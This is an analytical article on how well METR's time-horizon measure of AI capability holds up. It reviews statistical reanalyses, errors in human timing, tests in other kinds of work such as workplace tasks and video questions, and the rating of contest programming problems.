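A flexible curve will nearly always fit the data better than a straight line, so a fair comparison uses tasks left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Keeping each family in one group matters because a statistical model fitted to results on one crossword has an unfair advantage in predicting results on another. Two of their four scores measure the overall accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

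With three ways of weighting the families, this gave 12 comparisons. The baseline was a variant of METR's formula with the same slope for every language model, which had done better than the original version on 11 of the 12. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model did better than this baseline on all 12, and so did a simpler one with the curve but no family or task effects. The 12 comparisons reuse the same data, so they are far from independent. Much of the gain came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual language models the difference was too uncertain to show which method did better.

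### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

Those models gain the most because of the shape of the curve. Over the whole suite, human time predicts difficulty for models well, and the curve is close to a straight line for most of its length, but it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

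With the slope from the o3 example (β = 0.86), METR's formula predicts that a model with an even chance at 3-minute tasks would succeed at only 12% of 30-minute tasks. But if tasks of both lengths are about equally hard, the model would also succeed at nearly half of the 30-minute tasks, and a small gain in ability could move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, is in this range. For some models in the range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

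They distinguish two properties that a time horizon needs. Predictiveness means that human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for models. Comparability means that multiplying human time by a given factor increases difficulty by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Human time could be predictive overall without being comparable, and this is close to being true of METR's tasks.

To check how well human time predicts difficulty, they plot each task's estimated difficulty against the logarithm of its human time, with both in standard deviations, and compare the curve with a reference line of slope 0.71. If the relation were a straight line with that slope, the correlation would be 0.71 and human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. From 2 to 30 minutes, the curve is much flatter than the reference line, so human time does little to predict difficulty in that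 range. For example, it is hard to tell whether a 5-minute task or a 20-minute task will be harder for a model.

A second plot shows each model's predicted success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch, whereas the lines for different lengths would be evenly spaced if human time were comparable throughout. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length.

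Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability estimates to minutes and compared them with METR's published horizons. The two sets match almost perfectly (R-squared of 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons match METR's. A model's ability estimate depends on its results on every task, so a flat region in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's straight line fit the whole range well enough to recover nearly the same abilities.

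Within the flat region, a published horizon of "15 minutes" therefore works better as a score for general ability on the suite than as an estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The ranking of models and the trend in ability hardly change.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, raises a more basic doubt about comparability. If benchmark results show only which model is better, not by how much, nobody can use them to measure how fast AI is progressing. Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows where minutes and difficulty diverge, but it doesn't remove this doubt, because measuring difficulty in log odds is also a choice of scale.

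Their tests also assume, without checking, that the tasks represent real software work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time means the same thing for every task. The curve may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends.

### Hard tasks and the 80% horizon

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a similar statistical model, in which a task's difficulty is a linear function of log human time plus a random effect for each task. Moss judged the linear fit decent but found that tasks were widely scattered around the line. A sizeable share were as hard for models as a typical task that takes people 22 times as long.

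This scatter matters most for the 80% horizon, which can mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. For example, a model might face three tasks of the same length, with odds of success of 4 to 1 (80%) on the middle one, 20 times better (99%) on the easy one, and 20 times worse (17%) on the hard one. Its average success rate would be 65%, because the hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one raises it. The model would average 80% only on shorter tasks.

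Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for tasks in general. METR's published estimate was about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

METR staff disagreed. METR fits its curve to the results of all the tasks, including hard ones, so the curve already partly reflects the scatter. Moss accepted that he had wrongly described METR's horizons as applying to tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR agreed that success over all tasks is the right quantity, but in a separate Bayesian analysis got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The most likely reason Moss's 80% horizons are shorter is that he treated timed and estimated task lengths alike. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which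 makes the horizons too short. The factor of ten is therefore probably a large exaggeration, though the correct 80% horizon is still unclear.

Moss also tried four curves for the growth of ability over time, and all fitted the data about equally well. With steady growth, horizons double every 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1) and reach one month of human work around September 2028. With quadratic, accelerating growth, they reach one month around November 2027. Recent reports of models finishing week-long tasks suggest that at least the 2028 date is too late.

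### METR's checks on its own method

In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa, the original study's first author, warns against taking individual horizons too literally. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed at the same tasks.

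METR's March 2026 note, by Alexander Barry, examines the choices behind the curve. It followed the discovery that METR's software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Barry found that failures on easy tasks can distort METR's time horizons. METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper, which nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon to more than 2 hours but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better.

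Barry tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to human time, including simple moving averages and curves that allow for occasional slips on easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions on held-out families, evidently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used the shared-slope version as their baseline.

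The horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are included. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by at most 5 to 10% for most models but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop is large simply because a few tasks have so much weight in the estimate.

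| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Every change in the table lowers the estimate. Little data constrains the curve beyond the longest tasks, so the strongest model's estimated horizon depends heavily on assumptions. Barry still considers the small number and particular mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Most of the alternative estimates fall within METR's wide confidence intervals.

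Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends separately, and a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of human time. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well under 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

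### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, and none of the six between two and four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, a field in which AI companies may hold back training for safety reasons. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could train on similar problems. One or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

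This is a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from the difference between two models released a few months apart. It matters less for the long-run trend, which covers six years and tasks that take humans from seconds to hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has since added longer tasks, but the strongest models now have time horizons at which tasks are scarce again.

shash42 also reconstructed the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope, ignoring which tasks the model had solved. The exponential trend reappeared. A METR author replied that the trend doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve, and showed that a cruder curve gives the same result. The trend arises because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' overall scores rise steadily.

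Both may be right. If overall accuracy alone can reproduce the trend, then the trend is not evidence that models find longer tasks harder. Evidence for that has to come from results on individual tasks. Under this method, a model that solved only the longest tasks could get the same horizon as one that solved only the shortest.

shash42 doubted that evidence too, suspecting that the strong correlation in Kwa and colleagues' chart came mainly from the SWAA questions, which take people less than a minute. A reader reran the regression without them. R-squared fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so the correlation weakened from −0.91 to −0.71. Spearman's correlation weakened by about as much, from −0.90 to −0.71, so the drop has little to do with the shape of the line.

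The METR author replied that a narrower range usually has this effect, and that METR had written the SWAA questions partly to widen the range so that a real relation would show up clearly.

The slope supports this answer because it hardly changes when SWAA is dropped. Each doubling of human time lowers average success by 7.2 percentage points with SWAA and by 7.6 without it, and narrowing the range should not change the slope of a linear relation. By the formula for restricted range, dropping SWAA would produce this fall in R-squared if it cut the spread of log human time by a little more than half. That is plausible, since the SWAA questions form a cluster far from the other tasks. For jobs that take minutes or hours, though, the correlation without SWAA, −0.71, is more relevant, and it still describes success averaged over many models.

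### Errors in the human times

All these analyses inherit the errors in METR's human times. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 because it has no usable timings for them. The share is much higher among long tasks. The statistician who replied to Moss estimated that only about 5 of the longest 30 tasks were timed.

Barry measured the errors by comparing several people's times on the same task and comparing estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's typical time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. So a task that METR estimates at 8 hours could take 2 hours or 32.

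Errors this large have little effect on the correlation across the whole suite but a large effect among long tasks. If every task length were an estimate with errors of this size, and the true lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the noise ceiling would be about 0.95 for tasks from one second to 30 hours, a range much wider than even the largest errors. For tasks from one hour to 30 hours, it would be about 0.68. Human time might then seem a poor guide to which long tasks models can do, even if the true relation were perfect.

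Errors in the human times can also bias the horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry estimated this effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, cut recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

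ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 includes the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. This raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them. The full increase is probably too large, since people often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

Differences between people matter even more. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than the intended professional by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are double what they should be, all the horizons are too, and the ratio between any two horizons is unchanged.

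Only errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the doubling time. Suppose that 8-minute tasks are timed correctly, but tasks recorded as 8 hours would take a typical professional 16 because METR's ablest contractors took on the hardest tasks. Progress from 8-minute to 8-hour tasks would then be a 120-fold increase instead of 60-fold, and the doubling time would be about 14% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa's note includes a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that with so few long tasks timed, consistent errors in the estimates could distort the measurement of how much progress sped up in 2025.

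### From model results back to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to predict how long tasks take humans from how difficult the tasks are for models, using results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. This should be possible if human time predicts difficulty for models, and it would be useful because running a model costs far less than paying engineers to work for days.

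They first estimated every task's difficulty from models' successes and failures alone, using a statistical model that also gives each task its own discrimination parameter. They then fitted a line predicting the logarithm of human time from this difficulty on METR's tasks. R-squared was 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They used this line to convert the difficulty of tasks in the other benchmarks into minutes without timing anyone on them.

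An R-squared of 0.81 still leaves large errors for individual tasks. If log human times are spread evenly over METR's range, a typical prediction will be off by a factor of about four, which is no better than the expert estimates METR already uses.

Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on Cybench, a set of security contest problems, against the time the first human solvers took. R-squared was only 0.45, but 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Both figures can be true if most of the times were fairly similar. Liu and colleagues had dropped the problems that no model solved, which would have removed many of the slowest ones and narrowed the range. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, estimated the times from the problem descriptions and ranked the problems roughly correctly, but consistently overestimated the times.

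On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's median predicted time rose with each of the annotators' time bands, and its predictions matched the bands better than the two language models' estimates did. This is encouraging evidence that BRIDGE orders the issues correctly, but it is a weak test of the times themselves. In METR's small check, contractors took far longer on the easy issues than the annotators expected. BRIDGE's scale comes mostly from contractors' times, so accurate predictions for those issues should be longer than the annotators' estimates.

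Liu and colleagues also calculated time horizons from the difficulty scale and found that the horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure. They describe this as independent validation, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human times to convert difficulty into minutes.

Inferring human time from model results also fails when a task is hard for models and people for different reasons. People took more than twice as long to complete Kwa and colleagues' modified file search as the original, but o1's results alone would suggest that the modified version was quicker for people.

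## Completion time in other kinds of work

METR's tasks are nearly all software or research jobs that a program can score, so the strong correlation there may not hold for driving, office work or management. In July 2025 METR published a first test of this by Kwa and Cheng, who applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Human time predicted success well in programming puzzles and contest mathematics. For questions about videos, the nearest equivalent was the length of the video, which had little effect on success. A survey of thousands of workplace tasks has since found that success falls only slightly as tasks get longer.

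### Nine benchmarks with borrowed or guessed times

Kwa and Cheng relied almost entirely on published model scores. Human times were harder to find, and they had to guess them for several benchmarks. For MATH, Kwa solved competition problems until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels, getting 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used his typical pace from preparing for job interviews, which was 8 minutes for an easy puzzle, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

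The completion times for the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours, partly reflect human solve rates. Kwa and Cheng assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes compared with 5. They then adjusted for failure by counting the total time people would spend if they tried a question one after another until somebody solved it. At the skill level they chose, 98% of people solve the first question and 10% solve the last, so the last counts as about four hours and the range grows from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. A correlation between these times and model success on the AIME is therefore largely a correlation with human solve rates.

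Kwa and Cheng used the slope β to judge whether human time tracks difficulty for models. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6 per doubling of human time, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. (This is as steep as the 0.86 in the o3 example, which used natural logarithms.) They considered a time horizon meaningless on any benchmark where more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, at which a doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28.

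The researchers could run this test only on benchmarks with scores for single items or for groups of items of different difficulty. For the other benchmarks, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would reproduce the model's overall score. The horizons for computer use and MATH therefore depend on the assumption that human time matters as much there as in software.

| Domain, 2025 results | Source of human times | Link between time and success | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
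|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Mostly timed professionals | Strong | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench) | Kwa's usual pace | Stronger than on METR's tasks | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | Estimates adjusted for solve rates | Similar for weak and strong models | 50 to 200+ minutes | About 3 months |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Kwa's own attempts | Untested | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
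| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Two experts per question | Weak for the best models | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recordings of people | Untested | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Distance at an assumed speed | Assumed | – | About 20 months |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Length of the video | Weak | Not meaningful | – |

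The slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper than METR's. The two would match only if hard puzzles took people 40 times as long as easy ones, but Kwa's times give a ratio of five. He and Cheng suspect that the hard puzzles are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo clearly succeeded less often on questions that took humans longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such decline. The link weakened similarly on Video-MME as that benchmark approached saturation.

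Kwa and Cheng's method for self-driving assumes that longer tasks are harder, so the result can't be used to test whether they are. They counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task and assumed a constant failure rate. A two-hour drive is then harder by definition, because the car has to get through two one-hour drives in a row.

### Videos, prices and mouse clicks

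On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

An hour of video may contain only a few relevant seconds, so Kwa and Cheng also used CG-Bench, which records how much footage a viewer needs for each answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the benchmark's 3,000 questions fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. On METR's tasks, success falls by about seven points per doubling.

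Nobody timed people answering the questions, so these results are weaker evidence about human time than they seem. A person with a video player can skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes. Kwa and Cheng think the number of steps needed to answer a question stays about the same however long the video is, and that may be true for people as well.

Prices were no better as a proxy for completion time. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with the amounts clients paid, and o1's success had no significant relation to the price. This surprised Kwa and Cheng because the jobs look much like METR's tasks. But a price also depends on how urgent the job is and how much the client can afford.

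OSWorld, which tests models on operating a desktop computer, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. A click takes a person about a second and rarely goes wrong, so it adds almost nothing to human completion time, but it was one of the hardest parts of the job for the models of 2025. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain models' short horizons in computer use, though, because their horizons were also short on WebArena, where they can read a web page's code.

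A gap like this lowers the correlation when researchers combine different kinds of work. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, with METR's slope in both. It would succeed at 97% of the software tasks that take people two minutes and 50% of the computer-use tasks that take them as long. Human time could therefore order the tasks correctly within each field and still predict success poorly when the fields are combined.

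### Workers' ratings of 12,000 workplace scenarios

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, run at MIT. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into short, realistic scenarios that included all the information needed to do the work.

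Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, responded to each scenario in up to 700 words. An online survey participant with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five responses from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning that a manager would accept the response without edits. The participant also estimated how long the task takes a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and 80% of the estimates were between half an hour and 25 hours. The final data include 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 tasks.

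Models succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate. The table compares the success rates this curve predicts with those from the o3 example.

| Human time | Workplace tasks, all 41 models | METR's tasks, o3 example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
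| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 30 hours | 54% | 8% |

The slope is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of the minimum that Kwa and Cheng set for a meaningful time horizon. Given the spread of the times, this slope implies a correlation of about −0.09 between log human time and whether a worker accepts a response. Averaging the five responses to each scenario would remove some random variation, but would strengthen the correlation to about −0.2 at most. Even then, the task that takes people longer would be harder for models in only about 56% of random pairs.

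When the slope is this flat, a small gain in success rate greatly lengthens the time horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to about 70%. On this curve, that gain means the length of task that models complete 60% of the time grows about 40-fold. Mertens and colleagues accordingly find that the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but they prefer to measure progress by success rates because such fast doubling can come from very little improvement. With METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same gain would lengthen the horizon by only about two-thirds.

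The slope was nearly the same for the best models of 2023–2024 (−0.27) and those of 2025 (−0.28), so newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones. However, models with more than 100 billion parameters had a steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 versus −0.23), because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

### Why the slope is so much flatter than METR's

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times as steep as in their own workplace data. The contrast is larger for individual models. METR's curves for these have an average steepness of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase, while single-model curves in the workplace data are mostly no steeper than the pooled one. The pooled METR curve is probably shallower because it combines models as far apart as GPT-2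 and o1.

The slope isn't flat just because the sample combines very different occupations, though combining software and computer use would flatten a slope. Controlling for occupation, model and the workers' characteristics makes it slightly flatter, at −0.17 to −0.25. Separate slopes for the 22 job families are also shallow. The steepest is −0.39, for personal care and service, and about half can't be distinguished from zero. Computer and mathematical work, the family closest to METR's tasks, has a slope of −0.29.

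If anything, differences between job families make human time look like a better predictor of success than it is. Architecture and engineering tasks average 21 hours and a 55% success rate, while healthcare support tasks average 1.3 hours and 68%. Across the families, the correlation between the logarithm of average time and the success rate is about −0.7. From these averages alone, human time would seem to predict success almost as well on workplace tasks as it does in METR's suite with the shortest questions excluded.

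The range of durations explains little of the difference in slope. The workplace data have few very short tasks, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only flattens the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. The narrower range does lower the correlation in the workplace data.

Errors in the workers' estimates are a more serious problem, because random errors in the times flatten the slope. Each scenario's time comes from roughly one person's guess, whereas Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's timed tasks typically had about four human attempts each. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR, which they consider implausible.

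That threshold may be too high. The reported times include the errors, so the true times must vary less than the reported ones. If three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of reported time were error, that alone would flatten a slope of −1.08 to about −0.27. The typical error, by the usual formula, would then be a factor of only about 2.4. But the true times of the middle 80% of tasks would span a factor of about 7 rather than 50, which seems too narrow for such varied work. If the workers' errors were as large as those METR found in its own experts' estimates, about half of the variance would be error and the corrected slope would be about −0.54. Poor estimates could therefore plausibly explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

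Some errors could instead make the slope look steeper than it is. Nearly all the workers estimated the time after reading the responses, so a worker who had just read five good answers may have decided that the task was quick. A meticulous worker may also both take longer over the task and be harder to please.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, has better timings. At least two people did each task without AI help, and a third did it if their times differed a lot. The benchmark uses the average of the two shortest valid times. Timing even a few hundred of the workplace scenarios this way would give a good estimate of how much the guesses flatten the slope.

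Human grading may also help explain the flatter slope. One wrong line can make a script fail METR's automatic scoring, while a worker reading a plausible memo may miss an error or forgive it. Lenient standards don't seem to be the reason, because the slope is no steeper when success requires at least average quality (−0.26) or superior quality (−0.21). If workers randomly got a fifth of their verdicts wrong, the measured fall in success would shrink by 40%, and they would have to get more than a third wrong to explain the whole gap. The larger worry is that mistakes are harder to spot in responses to long tasks, and using stricter thresholds doesn't test for that.

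The scenarios may also leave out much of the work that makes some tasks take so long. Typing 700 words takes a person well under an hour, so most of a 25-hour task must go to other work, such as collecting information, opening files or talking to colleagues. The scenario gives the model the information and asks only for the text. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes work with files and software and repeated exchanges with other people. If the worker's 25 hours include those activities, they cover a bigger job than the one the model did.

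Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the tasks themselves differ. In their theory, a task contains critical steps, and the model fails at its first fatal mistake. The slope is steep if longer tasks have many more steps that depend on one another, as in a program where every function has to work. A longer training plan for new staff may only have more sections, and a weak section needn't ruin the rest. This explanation fits the flat results for video questions, where length doesn't seem to add steps, but nobody has counted the dependent steps in the workplace tasks.

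### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks from AI research in which success depends on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

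*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar result when it asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It kept 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong and fairly consistent opinions. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which is still below the human estimate.

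A researcher can probably compare two proposals in minutes. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so human completion time would predict near-perfect results from Fable 5. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among researchers, who don't get close to 100% either. The rest suggests that some quick judgements are much harder for models than the time they take people implies.

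One likely reason is that models get better feedback on some kinds of work than on others. Newsroom America notes that developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. If two tasks each take a person three hours, a model may have had far more useful training for the one with a checkable answer.

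It is also unclear how to define human completion time for such tasks. METR's standard measure uses the times of successful attempts, so someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. A researcher might choose a research direction in an afternoon and learn only years later whether it was a good one.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Designing a study takes substantial work, while a good question can occur to someone in a moment, so ranking the two by human completion time could easily put them in the wrong order of difficulty for models. The evidence on research judgement is mixed, however, as Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses which conclude that AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds that of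 human experts.

Unclear goals may shorten horizons even in ordinary technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI performance in real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, for the same models. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from an index of general capability, and METR's own 80% horizons are uncertain. Some of the jobs that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, which would shorten the internal horizons. But these problems alone probably don't explain such a large gap, and Naam attributes much of it to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with automatic scoring tend to leave out.

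## Contest problems in mathematics, programming and security

Contest results measure human difficulty far better than one worker's guess at how long a task takes, because hundreds or thousands of people attempt the same problems and are trying to win. Organisers write new problems for every contest, so researchers can also test models on problems that were not in their training data. But contestants are a select group who train for these events, so a "medium" problem may be impossible for almost everyone else.

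The measure of difficulty depends on the contest. Programming sites give each problem a rating based on how strong a contestant has to be to solve it. At a mathematical olympiad the usual measure is the mean score on each problem, and in security contests it is the time until the first team solves a challenge.

### Programming problems and their ratings

Codeforces, the leading site for programming contests, gives every contestant a rating that rises with good results. After a contest it also rates each problem. A problem's rating, d, is the contestant rating at which the chance of solving it is 50%. For a contestant with rating r,

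P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

This is the Rasch formula with a different unit. Each 400 points by which a person's rating exceeds a problem's multiplies the odds of solving it by ten. Someone rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, a 91% chance at 1600, and a 9% chance at 2400.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used these ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* to test 20 models. They collected the benchmark's 584 problems from Codeforces and major student contests as each contest took place, before solutions appeared online. They count problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones.

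| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 592 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 37% | 1% | 0% | 992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 10% | 0% | 1442 |
| o3-mini | 78% | 17% | 0% | 1777 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 25% | 0% | 1992 |
| o4-mini-high | 83% | 54% | 0% | 2116 |

All 20 models did better on easy problems than on medium ones, and none solved a hard one. So on average, problems that are harder for contestants are harder for models too.

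But o4-mini-high's success rate declines less steeply than the formula predicts. With a rating of 2116, it should solve about 66% of problems rated 2000 and only 10% of those rated 2500. It solved 54% of the medium problems, which would fit the formula only if nearly all of them were rated close to 2100. The rating and the success rates may come from slightly different sets of problems, which could partly explain the mismatch. Another likely reason is that o4-mini-high is much better at some types of problem than others.

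### Equal ratings, different success

A team that included olympiad medallists labelled each problem by type. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the "two pointers" problems, in which a program scans a list from two positions at once. It solved 37% of the "segment tree" problems, which call for a data structure for quickly computing results over ranges of a list. The segment tree problems were also much harder for people, with an average rating of 2629 compared with 1777, so the gap in success rates may not mean that o4-mini-high is better at two pointers.

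Solving the formula for the model's rating gives a fairer comparison:

- Two pointers: 1777 + 400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1970
- Segment tree: 2629 + 400 × log₁₀(0.37 / 0.63) ≈ 2540

Zheng and colleagues, who take each problem's rating into account, get ratings of 1923 and 2495. On interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge's program, o4-mini-high's rating drops to around 1500.

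For two problems rated 2000, which contestants find equally hard, the formula predicts that o4-mini-high would solve one that needs a segment tree 95% of the time and an interactive one 5% of the time. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has only 38 segment tree problems and 21 interactive ones. People's ratings also vary by problem type, but less than models' ratings do.

Models generally did well on problems that need standard techniques or step-by-step derivations, and badly on problems that depend on noticing something. In one problem of the second type, two players take turns repainting a row of cells. The solver has to work out small cases and notice that the results repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about twenty lines. Most models' ratings were below 1500 in most categories that depend on such observations.

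Long, fiddly code is hard for people to write under time pressure but easy for models. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in implementing them. A problem's rating combines both kinds of difficulty, so a high rating that comes mainly from tedious code overstates how hard the problem is for a model.

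The gap between problem types also depends on how researchers run the test. With ten attempts instead of one, o4-mini-medium's rating rose from 1793 to 2334. Three of the five types that gained most depend on noticing something, where a lucky guess can work. Zheng and colleagues also didn't let models run code. With a terminal, a model could try small cases and look for a pattern, as a person would.

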